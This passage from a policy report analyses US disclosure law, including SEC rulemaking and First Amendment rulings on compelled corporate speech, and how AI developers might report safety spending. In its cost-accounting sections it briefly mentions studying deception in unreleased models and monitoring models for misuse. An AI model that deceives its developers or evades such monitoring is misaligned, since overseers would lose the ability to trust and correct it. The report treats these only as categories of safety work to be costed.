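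The SEC cites the EU's retreat as evidence against detailed reporting rules. Dewey replies that the reduced EU requirements still go further than the SEC's climate rule in many respects. The EU's stated aim was to reduce the burden on companies, so its retreat is better evidence about the cost of reporting than about whether companies should report their effects on the public.

### What the SEC now thinks it can require

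In a January 2026 statement opening the review of Regulation S-K, SEC chair Atkins compared the growth of the rules to a gym locker becoming an AI data center and asked for ways to limit required disclosure to material information.

Most of the more than 100 items in Regulation S-K have no materiality test, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026). The committee, a research group whose members include business and finance leaders, recommends applying one to every item. Business Roundtable (2026), which represents more than 200 chief executives, also wants to abolish the special dollar threshold for environmental proceedings in Item 103 and to free companies from having to state that they have nothing material to report.

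These changes would shorten filings but create more of the ambiguous blanks that GAO's reviewers struggled with. The committee itself values Regulation S-K's standard categories because they help investors compare companies, and comparison becomes harder when each company decides which categories to omit.

The SEC explains its view of its legal authority most fully in the climate proposal of May 2026. The argument has four main steps:

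1. Congress listed what companies must disclose, with 32 items for public offerings and 12 categories for listed securities. The SEC calls these "business or financial characteristics".
2. The SEC can add to these requirements or adapt them, but only with information of a comparable kind.
3. "Public interest" takes its meaning from the purpose of the securities laws, so it means the public's interest in well-functioning securities markets.
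4. "Protection of investors" does not cover everything that some investors want. What reasonable investors have in common is an interest in financial returns, so materiality is a financial concept.

The SEC adds that a question as important as climate policy needs a clear instruction from Congress, and that Congress gave EPA the job of collecting emissions reports. It also believes that detailed rules about one risk pressure companies to manage that risk in a particular way, which intrudes on state corporate law. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Proposed Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, Peirce similarly argues that using securities disclosure to change companies' behavior exceeds the SEC's authority.

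Much of this resembles what the SEC said in the 1970s, before it won *NRDC v. SEC*. But Dewey points out that several long-standing requirements, including risk factors and management's discussion of results, have no direct equivalent on Congress's lists. Courts have also treated corporate governance, legal violations and damage to a company's reputation as material. Dewey warns that the SEC's reading would endanger any requirement not closely tied to those lists or to financial information. A group of former SEC officials and securities experts found no legal basis to doubt the agency's authority over climate disclosure (*Bipartisan Group of Former SEC Officials and Securities Experts*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

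The SEC's reading of "public interest" is stronger than its reading of the lists. Courts have often interpreted that phrase in light of a law's purpose, which weakens Williams's argument. But the power to require "such other information" is hard to reconcile with reading the lists as nearly closed. The courts will decide, because they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

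A safety spending rule would pass part of the SEC's test. Spending is a financial matter, and the SEC describes its 1970s rule on the cost of environmental compliance as generally consistent with the securities laws. But the vaccine maker's $20 million would probably not be material, and the SEC also objects to singling out one kind of risk. Congress could remove both obstacles by passing a law that requires companies to disclose the figure.

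### The proposal to end the shareholder proposal rule

Investors can also ask a company directly for information that no rule requires. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has owned as little as $2,000 of stock for three years can usually put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. A shareholder of the vaccine maker could propose that it publish its containment budget every year. Such votes are not binding, but *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) reports that companies can feel pressure to take them seriously.

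The SEC adopted the rule in 1942. It reasoned that a company's voting materials would be misleading if they left out a proposal that management knew a shareholder would raise, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could exclude a shareholder proposal. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop giving substantive answers for the coming season, with one narrow exception, and in August 2026 they stopped responding altogether, according to *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026).

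On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority, requires the agency to make judgments about state law, and has discouraged states from developing their own rules. The change would also give companies more freedom to use the votes that shareholders entrust to them against proposals left out of the company's materials, though shareholders could opt out for their own shares. A separate SEC proposal would abolish the notices that investors file with the agency when they campaign for a vote without collecting other shareholders' proxies.

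Before the SEC acted, a coalition of investor advocates petitioned it to "largely retain the rule" (ESG Dive, 2026). As You Sow (2026), which files proposals on behalf of shareholders, condemned the plan as ending federal protection of shareholders' right to raise concerns about corporate risk. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that others fear a "race to bottom" between states and that experts think a lawsuit could delay the change. On December 1, McRitchie (2026) was still publishing arguments, in *Lobby Day*, for Congress to oppose the rescission.

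The proposal also weakens one of the SEC's arguments for withdrawing the climate rule. The agency said that investors who want more than material information should get it through the market, from companies that choose to provide it. Shareholder proposals are one way investors persuade companies to do so. States could create a replacement, and a large fund can still arrange a meeting with the chief executive, but a shareholder with $2,000 of stock in the vaccine maker would probably have no practical way to make the company answer.

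## Free speech challenges to disclosure mandates in the United States

If Congress required companies to report their safety spending, a company could challenge the law under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has long held that freedom of speech includes a right not to speak, and a law that makes a company publish a figure compels it to speak. Courts uphold many such laws, including ones that require food labels. The outcome usually depends on how strictly a court reviews the law, and judges disagree about how strict that review should be.

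### How strictly courts review a disclosure law

| Level of review | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The law requires factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other laws on commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
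| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |

Intermediate scrutiny of commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned an electric utility from running advertisements that promoted electricity use. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest but struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for products that would not raise total energy use.

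The Court set a more lenient test for laws that require factual disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of a service.

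Both tests cover only commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. Courts disagree about how much further the category extends. A report on a chemical plant's safety spending doesn't offer chemicals for sale, although people may use it to decide whether to buy the company's products or shares. A court that decides the report isn't commercial speech will normally apply strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

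*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made it harder for governments to defend disclosure mandates under *Zauderer*. California had required licensed clinics, including some that counseled women against abortion, to post a notice that the state provided free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The majority said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

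Since then, companies have had more reason to argue that a true statement is controversial, and the controversy doesn't have to be political. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to court decisions against California's cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, which forms in some foods during cooking. Scientific disagreement about the risk was enough to make the warnings controversial.

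### Conflict minerals and meat labels

The Dodd-Frank Act, which requires mine safety disclosure, is also meant to reduce the money that armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) earn from minerals. A company that needs tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into where they came from. If it has reason to believe they may have come from the DRC or a neighboring country, it must investigate its supply chain and report to the SEC. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, the company also had to list in the report and on its website any products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". After a transition period, a phone maker that couldn't trace its tin would have had to use those words even if no armed group had received any of its money.

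In April 2014, the appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit struck down the required "conflict free" description in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. The majority considered the term a metaphor rather than a factual description of a product, and reasoned that the requirement made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. It also found that the government had not shown why milder alternatives would fail, such as letting companies describe their products in their own words or having the SEC compile its own list from their reports.

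Three months later, in *American Meat Institute v. USDA*, the full D.C. Circuit rejected the judges' assumption that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct a deception. The Agriculture Department required meat labels to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, but did not claim that unlabeled meat deceived shoppers. The court upheld the labels because of the long history of origin labeling, the evidence that shoppers wanted the information, and its usefulness in an outbreak of foodborne disease. It held that these together amounted to a substantial interest and left open whether a lesser one would be enough. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but warned that an interest in informing consumers can't be enough by itself, since every disclosure law serves it.

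The conflict minerals case went back to its original three judges, who reached the same result by two votes to one in August 2015. The majority now held that *Zauderer* applies to advertising and product labels, and that a conflict minerals report is neither. It added that the description would fail under *Zauderer* anyway, because the government had only speculated that the description would reduce the violence and because "conflict free" was not a purely factual and uncontroversial term.

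The other reporting duties survived, and companies still file the reports, although SEC staff said in 2017 that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that stopped after the initial inquiry into origin. The manufacturers had challenged only the description under the First Amendment, so the court never decided whether the government could compel the rest. The case is therefore strong evidence against making companies describe themselves in the government's words, but weaker evidence that a purely factual report would survive a challenge.

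In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, applied *Zauderer* to a rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. It found no First Amendment violation, although the SEC lost on other grounds. The Fifth and D.C. Circuits therefore disagree about whether *Zauderer*, the easiest test for the government to pass, covers company reports to investors.

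### Numbers under contested headings

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. They also had to explain how they enforced their policies on those categories and count the posts they had flagged in each. The reports went to the state's attorney general, who had to publish them. X sued. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the company in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

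California argued that it only required companies to disclose policies they already had. The court thought a company could not report under these headings without taking a position on what counts as hate speech or misinformation, which it called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It also found that the reports did not propose a sale or otherwise qualify as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement probably failed. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. In 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce the provisions on these categories.

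The court also blocked the requirement to report counts of flagged posts, although those counts came from the companies' own records. A disclosure mandate can therefore fail a free speech challenge even when it requires only figures. A requirement to report the number of moderators by language, like the EU's, would probably have a better chance of surviving because the language categories are not disputed.

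### California's climate reporting laws

The Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from judgments more clearly in November 2026, in a case about two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change every two years. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

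Business groups sued over California's SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024. District judge Otis Wright refused to block either law in August 2025. On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that neither law regulates commercial speech and that both fail strict scrutiny. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 proceed, and the challengers withdrew an emergency request to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

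The appeals court decided the case on November 9, 2026:

| Requirement | What companies report | Kind of speech | Review | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from their own sources and from the energy they buy | Commercial | Intermediate | Probably constitutional |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | Noncommercial | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
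| SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks and responses | Noncommercial | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |

The majority considered Scope 1 and 2 figures commercial because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to its investors. It wrote that such figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The judges did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, since the requirement passed the stricter test. They credited studies finding that such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. They also rejected the argument that California should have covered only public companies.

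California also justified the reports as a way to counter misleading environmental claims by companies. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court rejected this justification because the record didn't show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

To report Scope 3 emissions, companies would have to collect data from other businesses or use industry averages. The court found neither accurate enough to justify the requirement, and California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. SB 261 failed because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. All three judges agreed on SB 261, but Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California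 from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

The preliminary ruling determines which requirements California may enforce while the lawsuit continues, but the district court has not yet decided whether any of them is constitutional. Companies' first Scope 1 and 2 reports remained due on November 10, the day after the decision. Judge Wright must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If not, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could also become unenforceable. A request for the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was due around November 23, according to WilmerHale, and Supreme Court review is also possible.

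### xAI and the training data law

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation.

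On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* because he thought the case was too far removed from misleading advertising. He said it was too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI's trade secret claim also failed at this stage because the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

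xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would stop.

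California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supports relaxed review for laws that spread accurate information about products, according to its page on *xAI v. Bonta*. The climate ruling should help their case, because summaries of training data, like reports of Scope 1 emissions, state facts about a company's own operations. But the judges in the climate case relied on the figures' importance to investors, while California defends AB 2013 mainly as help for users choosing a product. The judges in xAI's case could treat that difference as important.

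### Could a state compel a safety figure?

Suppose a state considers requiring large chemical makers to publish one of these statements every year:

- total research spending
- spending on gas scrubbers, valve inspections and emergency training, as the law defines them
- whether the company's safety spending is adequate

A requirement to disclose total research spending would be the hardest to challenge as compelled speech. The total is a fact about the company's own operations, public companies already calculate it for their accounts, and the requirement doesn't use the word "safety". However, the total doesn't show how much of the research concerned safety, so a court could find that publishing it does little to prevent accidents. The state would have a better case if it defended the law as a way to inform investors.

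The list of activities is probably the safest choice for a state that wants to know about safety. Like Scope 1 emissions, the figures describe what the company itself did. A company would need estimates to divide joint costs, and it would probably cite the court's criticism of estimates under Scope 3. But it would be dividing the invoiced price of its own reactor vessel, whereas Scope 3 requires a company to estimate other firms' emissions. A rule that also covered suppliers' safety spending would be easier to challenge.

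The state would still need evidence that its list does some good. California had studies linking reporting to lower emissions. No comparable study shows that publishing safety spending makes companies safer, and the mine safety research measured the effect of publishing citations rather than spending. A state could instead argue that companies exaggerate their commitment to safety and that the figures would correct a false impression. That argument could also satisfy judges who would limit *Zauderer* to cases of deception, but after the climate ruling the state would probably have to document the exaggeration.

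The adequacy statement would be the most likely to fail because, like SB 261, it demands a judgment on a question that has no agreed answer. A state could reply that federal law already requires managers of public companies to say whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. But managers make that assessment against an established framework, and it concerns the reliability of the accounts. An adequacy statement would be much less likely to fail if the law set the standard. For example, a reactor owner reports a calculation rather than an opinion when it states whether its decommissioning fund meets the NRC's minimum.

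A state that requires both the list and the adequacy statement also risks losing both, because a court that struck down the statement could find that the list cannot stand without it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by stating in the law that each requirement should survive if another fails.

Judges could also disagree about the word "safety". In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice to cell phone buyers that began by saying the federal government limits radio exposure "to assure safety". The notice referred to an existing federal standard, and the court did not think it forced retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Similarly, few people would dispute that a chemical plant inspects its valves for safety. But given the glyphosate and acrylamide decisions, a state would probably have more trouble defending a list that includes measures against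 a risk that scientists dispute.

The word "safety" is more contested in AI. Some people use "AI safety" mainly for preventing catastrophes, and others include stopping a chatbot from giving hateful or false answers. A law that made developers report spending on hateful answers would come close to the categories in *X Corp.* A developer might also object that having to report a small amount as "safety spending" forces it to confess to carelessness, much as manufacturers objected to "conflict free". Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring developers to report spending on specific, defined activities without the "safety" label. A government agency could then add up the figures and describe the total in its own words, as the D.C. Circuit suggested for conflict minerals.

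Even a neutral list would face different tests in different courts. The Fifth Circuit might apply *Zauderer*, while the D.C. Circuit would probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny to a report that is neither an advertisement nor a label. The Ninth Circuit would probably treat the list as it treated Scope 1 emissions, but Judge Bennett's vote shows that not all of its judges accept that reasoning.

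### Reports that only a regulator sees

A confidential report raises a different question, because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. Governments routinely require tax returns and other information they need to do their work, and courts have rarely treated this as a free speech problem. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to disclosing its holdings to the SEC. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim, partly because only the agency would see the information.

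A disclosure mandate can face a free speech challenge even if the reports are kept confidential. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. The state could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny, because businesses had to give opinions about what content is harmful. Confidentiality would therefore do more to protect a requirement to report a spending figure than a requirement to state whether the spending is adequate, since the second would still make a company form and write down an opinion at the government's demand.

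## Applying the precedents to frontier AI developers

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering. Like any company going public, it had to disclose its costs, but accounting rules do not require companies to report safety spending as a separate expense.

### What developers report now

Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. The company reported $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion, of which computing was 53%. An amended filing on November 2 added the third quarter, in which computing cost another $9.863 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

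Anthropic also divided the first-half computing bill by use, with most going to research and development and, by its estimate, less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). So a developer can already split its computing costs by purpose for investors. But safety work falls into both categories. Studying deception in an unreleased model is research, while screening customers' requests for signs of misuse is part of serving them.

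The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual governance as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had the impression that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That would make sense in a document meant to sell shares. A company has a reason to make safety look cheap to investors and expensive to regulators, which would be harder if it had to disclose a single figure for safety spending that both could see.

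Fundraising announcements are even less specific. When Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May, it listed safety and interpretability research among the expected uses of the money, alongside more computing (Anthropic, 2026). Almost any division of the money would be consistent with that description.

OpenAI had not filed accounts with the SEC for 2025. Its audited statement became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The statement showed $34 billion of costs, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, but the Microsoft figure does not show what the chips were used for. Before Anthropic's prospectus, outsiders relied on press reports for its costs too. Epoch AI, a research group, used them to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7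 billion on running them for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion included staff costs, which Epoch AI could not separate out.

Current AI laws, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, mainly require developers to write safety frameworks explaining how they will manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents.

### Two voluntary benchmarks

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed the best-known benchmark for safety spending in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

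Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. This is far below the benchmark of a third, and although the benchmark is a share of spending rather than computing, that difference is unlikely to explain the gap. If computing made up 60% of a developer's research budget and staff the other 40%, 6% of the computing would be 3.6% of the budget, and about three-quarters of the staff would have to work on safety to bring the total to a third. A broader definition of safety might explain the gap.

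OpenAI set itself a benchmark in July 2023, when it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to work on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

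Outsiders could not check the promise, because OpenAI had not published a schedule or a way of measuring the 20%. The 20% was also based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023, and the company kept growing. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its computing power grew at the same rate, OpenAI could have kept its promise even if the team's share had fallen below 1% after three years (20% ÷ 27).

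### Work with more than one purpose

Much of what developers call safety work also helps them sell models, so most of its cost is a joint cost:

- Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and much more useful to customers.
- Security keeps thieves away from a model that could be dangerous in their hands. It also protects the company's most valuable trade secret.
- Evaluation includes testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The same test measures programming skill, which customers pay for.
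- Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model. A team that finds out why a model gives false answers could use the result to detect deception or to make a more accurate product.

Interpretability is probably the easiest of the four to count, because a developer can identify the team and its projects, and the commercial benefit is often uncertain. Instruction training is the hardest because it is part of making the product, and the same examples can teach a model to be both helpful and careful.

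Donations are another doubtful case. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation matching program. If any of those donations supported safety research elsewhere, a disclosure rule would have to distinguish funding research from performing it, as the Frascati Manual does for R&D.

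### One budget under three definitions

A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion in a year. The narrow definition counts only work that has no commercial use. The broad one counts the full cost of everything that makes models safer or protects them. The incremental one counts how much more the developer spends than it would if it cared only about profit.

| | Cost ($ million) | Narrow | Broad | Incremental |
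|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and other research done only for safety | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction and safety training | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Other research and training | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 200 | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| Serving customers | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
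| **Total** | **10,000** | **400** | **3,000** | **820** |
| **Share of all spending** | | **4.0%** | **30.0%** | **8.2%** |

The safety share ranges from 4% to 30%, and training accounts for most of the difference. The share also depends on the denominator. The top four rows make up the developer's $6.4 billion research budget. Safety is 6.3% of that budget under the narrow definition, 9.4% under the incremental one and 37.5% under the broad one. The developer would meet the one-third benchmark under the broad definition but fall far short under the other two.

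The incremental figure depends heavily on a guess about how much a developer interested only in profit would have spent on instruction training. The table uses $1.8 billion, since customers want models that follow instructions. If the developer put that amount at $1.5 billion, its safety spending would rise from $820 million to $1.12 billion, or 11.2% of the total. Outsiders could not easily show which guess was better.

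None of the three definitions includes revenue that a developer gives up. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that had violated its usage policy. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Turning such customers away could cost more than everything in the incremental column, but no expense line would show it. Delaying a model's release to finish testing it has the same kind of hidden cost, like the output that mines lost as they became safer.

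### Dollars, staff or computing power

Dollars are the only unit that can combine salaries, chips and outside contracts, and auditors know how to trace them. But the price of computing varies. More than half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, $5.0 billion, was for short-term capacity, which the company said costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If an experiment costs $10 million on chips under a long contract and $15 million on chips rented at short notice, a developer could report 50% more safety spending for the same work. Pay can cause a similar distortion, because developers also pay staff in shares, which can become more expensive as the company's value rises.

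Staff counts are unaffected by price changes and easy to understand, but they would not have revealed the shortage of chips on OpenAI's team. They also become less informative as AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do more of the research. Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan. These statements concern AI research in general, but safety researchers use many of the same tools.

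Suppose a safety team has 40 researchers who run their own experiments. A year later it has 30, who direct agents that run five times as many experiments. A disclosure rule based on headcount would show a 25% cut, even though the team is doing far more work. A developer could also keep all 40 researchers but give its agents only to the teams working on new capabilities. The safety headcount would then stay the same while safety research fell behind capabilities research.

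Computing power would show both changes. Developers also have detailed records of it, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can log which project used them and for how long. But chips differ in speed, so a rule would need a common unit. Work that uses few chips, such as guarding a data center or consulting experts on biological weapons, would add very little to the total. A share measured over a short period can also mislead. If safety uses 6 of 100 units in an ordinary week and a large training run then doubles the total, the share falls to 3% with no change in safety work. A figure for the whole year would be more reliable than Anthropic's figure for one week.

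Disclosing both dollars and computing power would therefore be more useful than disclosing either alone. Staff numbers could still help readers interpret the other two figures, for example by showing whether a rise in spending came from higher pay or from hiring.

### An official list of activities

Under an official list like the EU Taxonomy's, developers would not have to explain their motives for each project. But the list might need revising every six months. To keep the figures comparable, developers could report under both the old and new lists for one reporting period after each revision.

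The Taxonomy's criteria are often numerical, such as emissions per tonne of cement, but AI has few equivalents. A list of safety work could include "testing for the ability to help build biological weapons" without much argument, but a numerical test for whether a training method counts as safety work would be difficult to write.

A list would also work badly for joint costs if it counted whole activities. In the hypothetical budget, instruction training would add either $2 billion or nothing to the safety figure, depending on whether the list included it. With a separate line for joint costs, the developer would report $400 million for safety alone and $2.6 billion for work with several purposes. Specific descriptions of activities would also be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a single "safety" heading.

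### The counterfactual question

A plant responding to the PACE survey could sometimes look up the price of a standard furnace to find out what it would have spent without pollution controls. An AI developer usually can't make a similar comparison, because it trains its own models and has no price for a version trained without regard to safety.

The question works better for measures that a developer can switch off. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring is an incremental figure, since engineers can compare the computing a system needs with and without a monitor. They could do the same for a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. For training, a developer could count the computing it used on examples added only to prevent harm, but this would miss cases where it changed the whole training method for safety.

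The incremental cost would also change with the market, as it did for the glass plant when the price of gas doubled. If business customers began to require monitoring, a developer interested only in profit would provide it, and the incremental cost would fall to zero even though the monitoring had not changed. A regulator that wants to know how much protection exists should therefore ask for the full cost as well.

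### A required amount

The nuclear rule sets a minimum because engineers had estimated the cost of dismantling a reactor. Nobody has a comparable estimate for making an AI model safe. The one-third benchmark is a judgment about priorities, and a legal minimum based on it would give developers a strong reason to relabel ordinary training as safety spending. The hypothetical developer could comply that way without doing any additional safety work.

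A required amount would make more sense if it came from the developer's own plan. Each year, the developer could state how much computing and money it intended to use for defined activities, then report what it used and explain large differences, as California's utilities do. OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been easy to check if it had specified an amount of computing for each year. However, a developer could protect itself by promising very little, unless a regulator had to approve the plan.

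The cost of closing a developer down would be a closer match to decommissioning. If a developer went bankrupt, somebody would have to guard or destroy its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a trust fund could pay for that. However, the amount would probably be small, and people could learn little from it about the safety of models in use.

### An audited note

An audited note would require project records and a written method for dividing shared costs. Anthropic's split between research and customer service suggests some of these records already exist. The third-quarter figures in its filing are unaudited, as Rijo points out, but an auditor could test a yearly figure against payroll, invoices and computing logs.

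Cost would not be a serious objection for the largest developers. The SEC estimated that maintaining its climate note would cost about $400,000 a year. An AI note that cost 50 times as much would come to $20 million a year, less than a fifth of the roughly $107 million Anthropic spent on computing per day in the third quarter.

An auditor could confirm that $300 million went to projects labeled as interpretability without knowing whether the label was right. To check the label, auditors would need technical experts and a definition strict enough to test, which again requires an official list.

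A note in company accounts would miss private developers, and a threshold based on group profit might exclude Google's AI work, which is part of Alphabet. A disclosure rule would therefore have to apply to the AI business itself.

### A confidential survey

Developers could describe individual projects in a confidential survey without helping competitors or thieves. The government would need staff who understood the answers and the power to compel them. It could ask for the narrow, broad and incremental spending figures together, although presenting all three in an annual report would be awkward to explain.

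Respondents' errors would cancel out much less among a few AI developers than they did in PACE. Suppose all respondents are the same size and each one's figure is typically wrong by 50%, in either direction. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is 50% ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of respondents. That is about 0.4% for the roughly 15,000 plants that answered PACE in 2005, and 22% for five AI developers. If all five developers misread the definition in the same way, their errors would not cancel out.

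With so few developers, the Bureau would probably have to withhold even the total. If it published a total of $3 billion for three companies, one that had spent $1 billion would know that the other two had spent $2 billion combined. Developers could report directly to an AI regulator instead, but its staff would need to know the work well enough to recognize an ordinary product test listed as a safety project.
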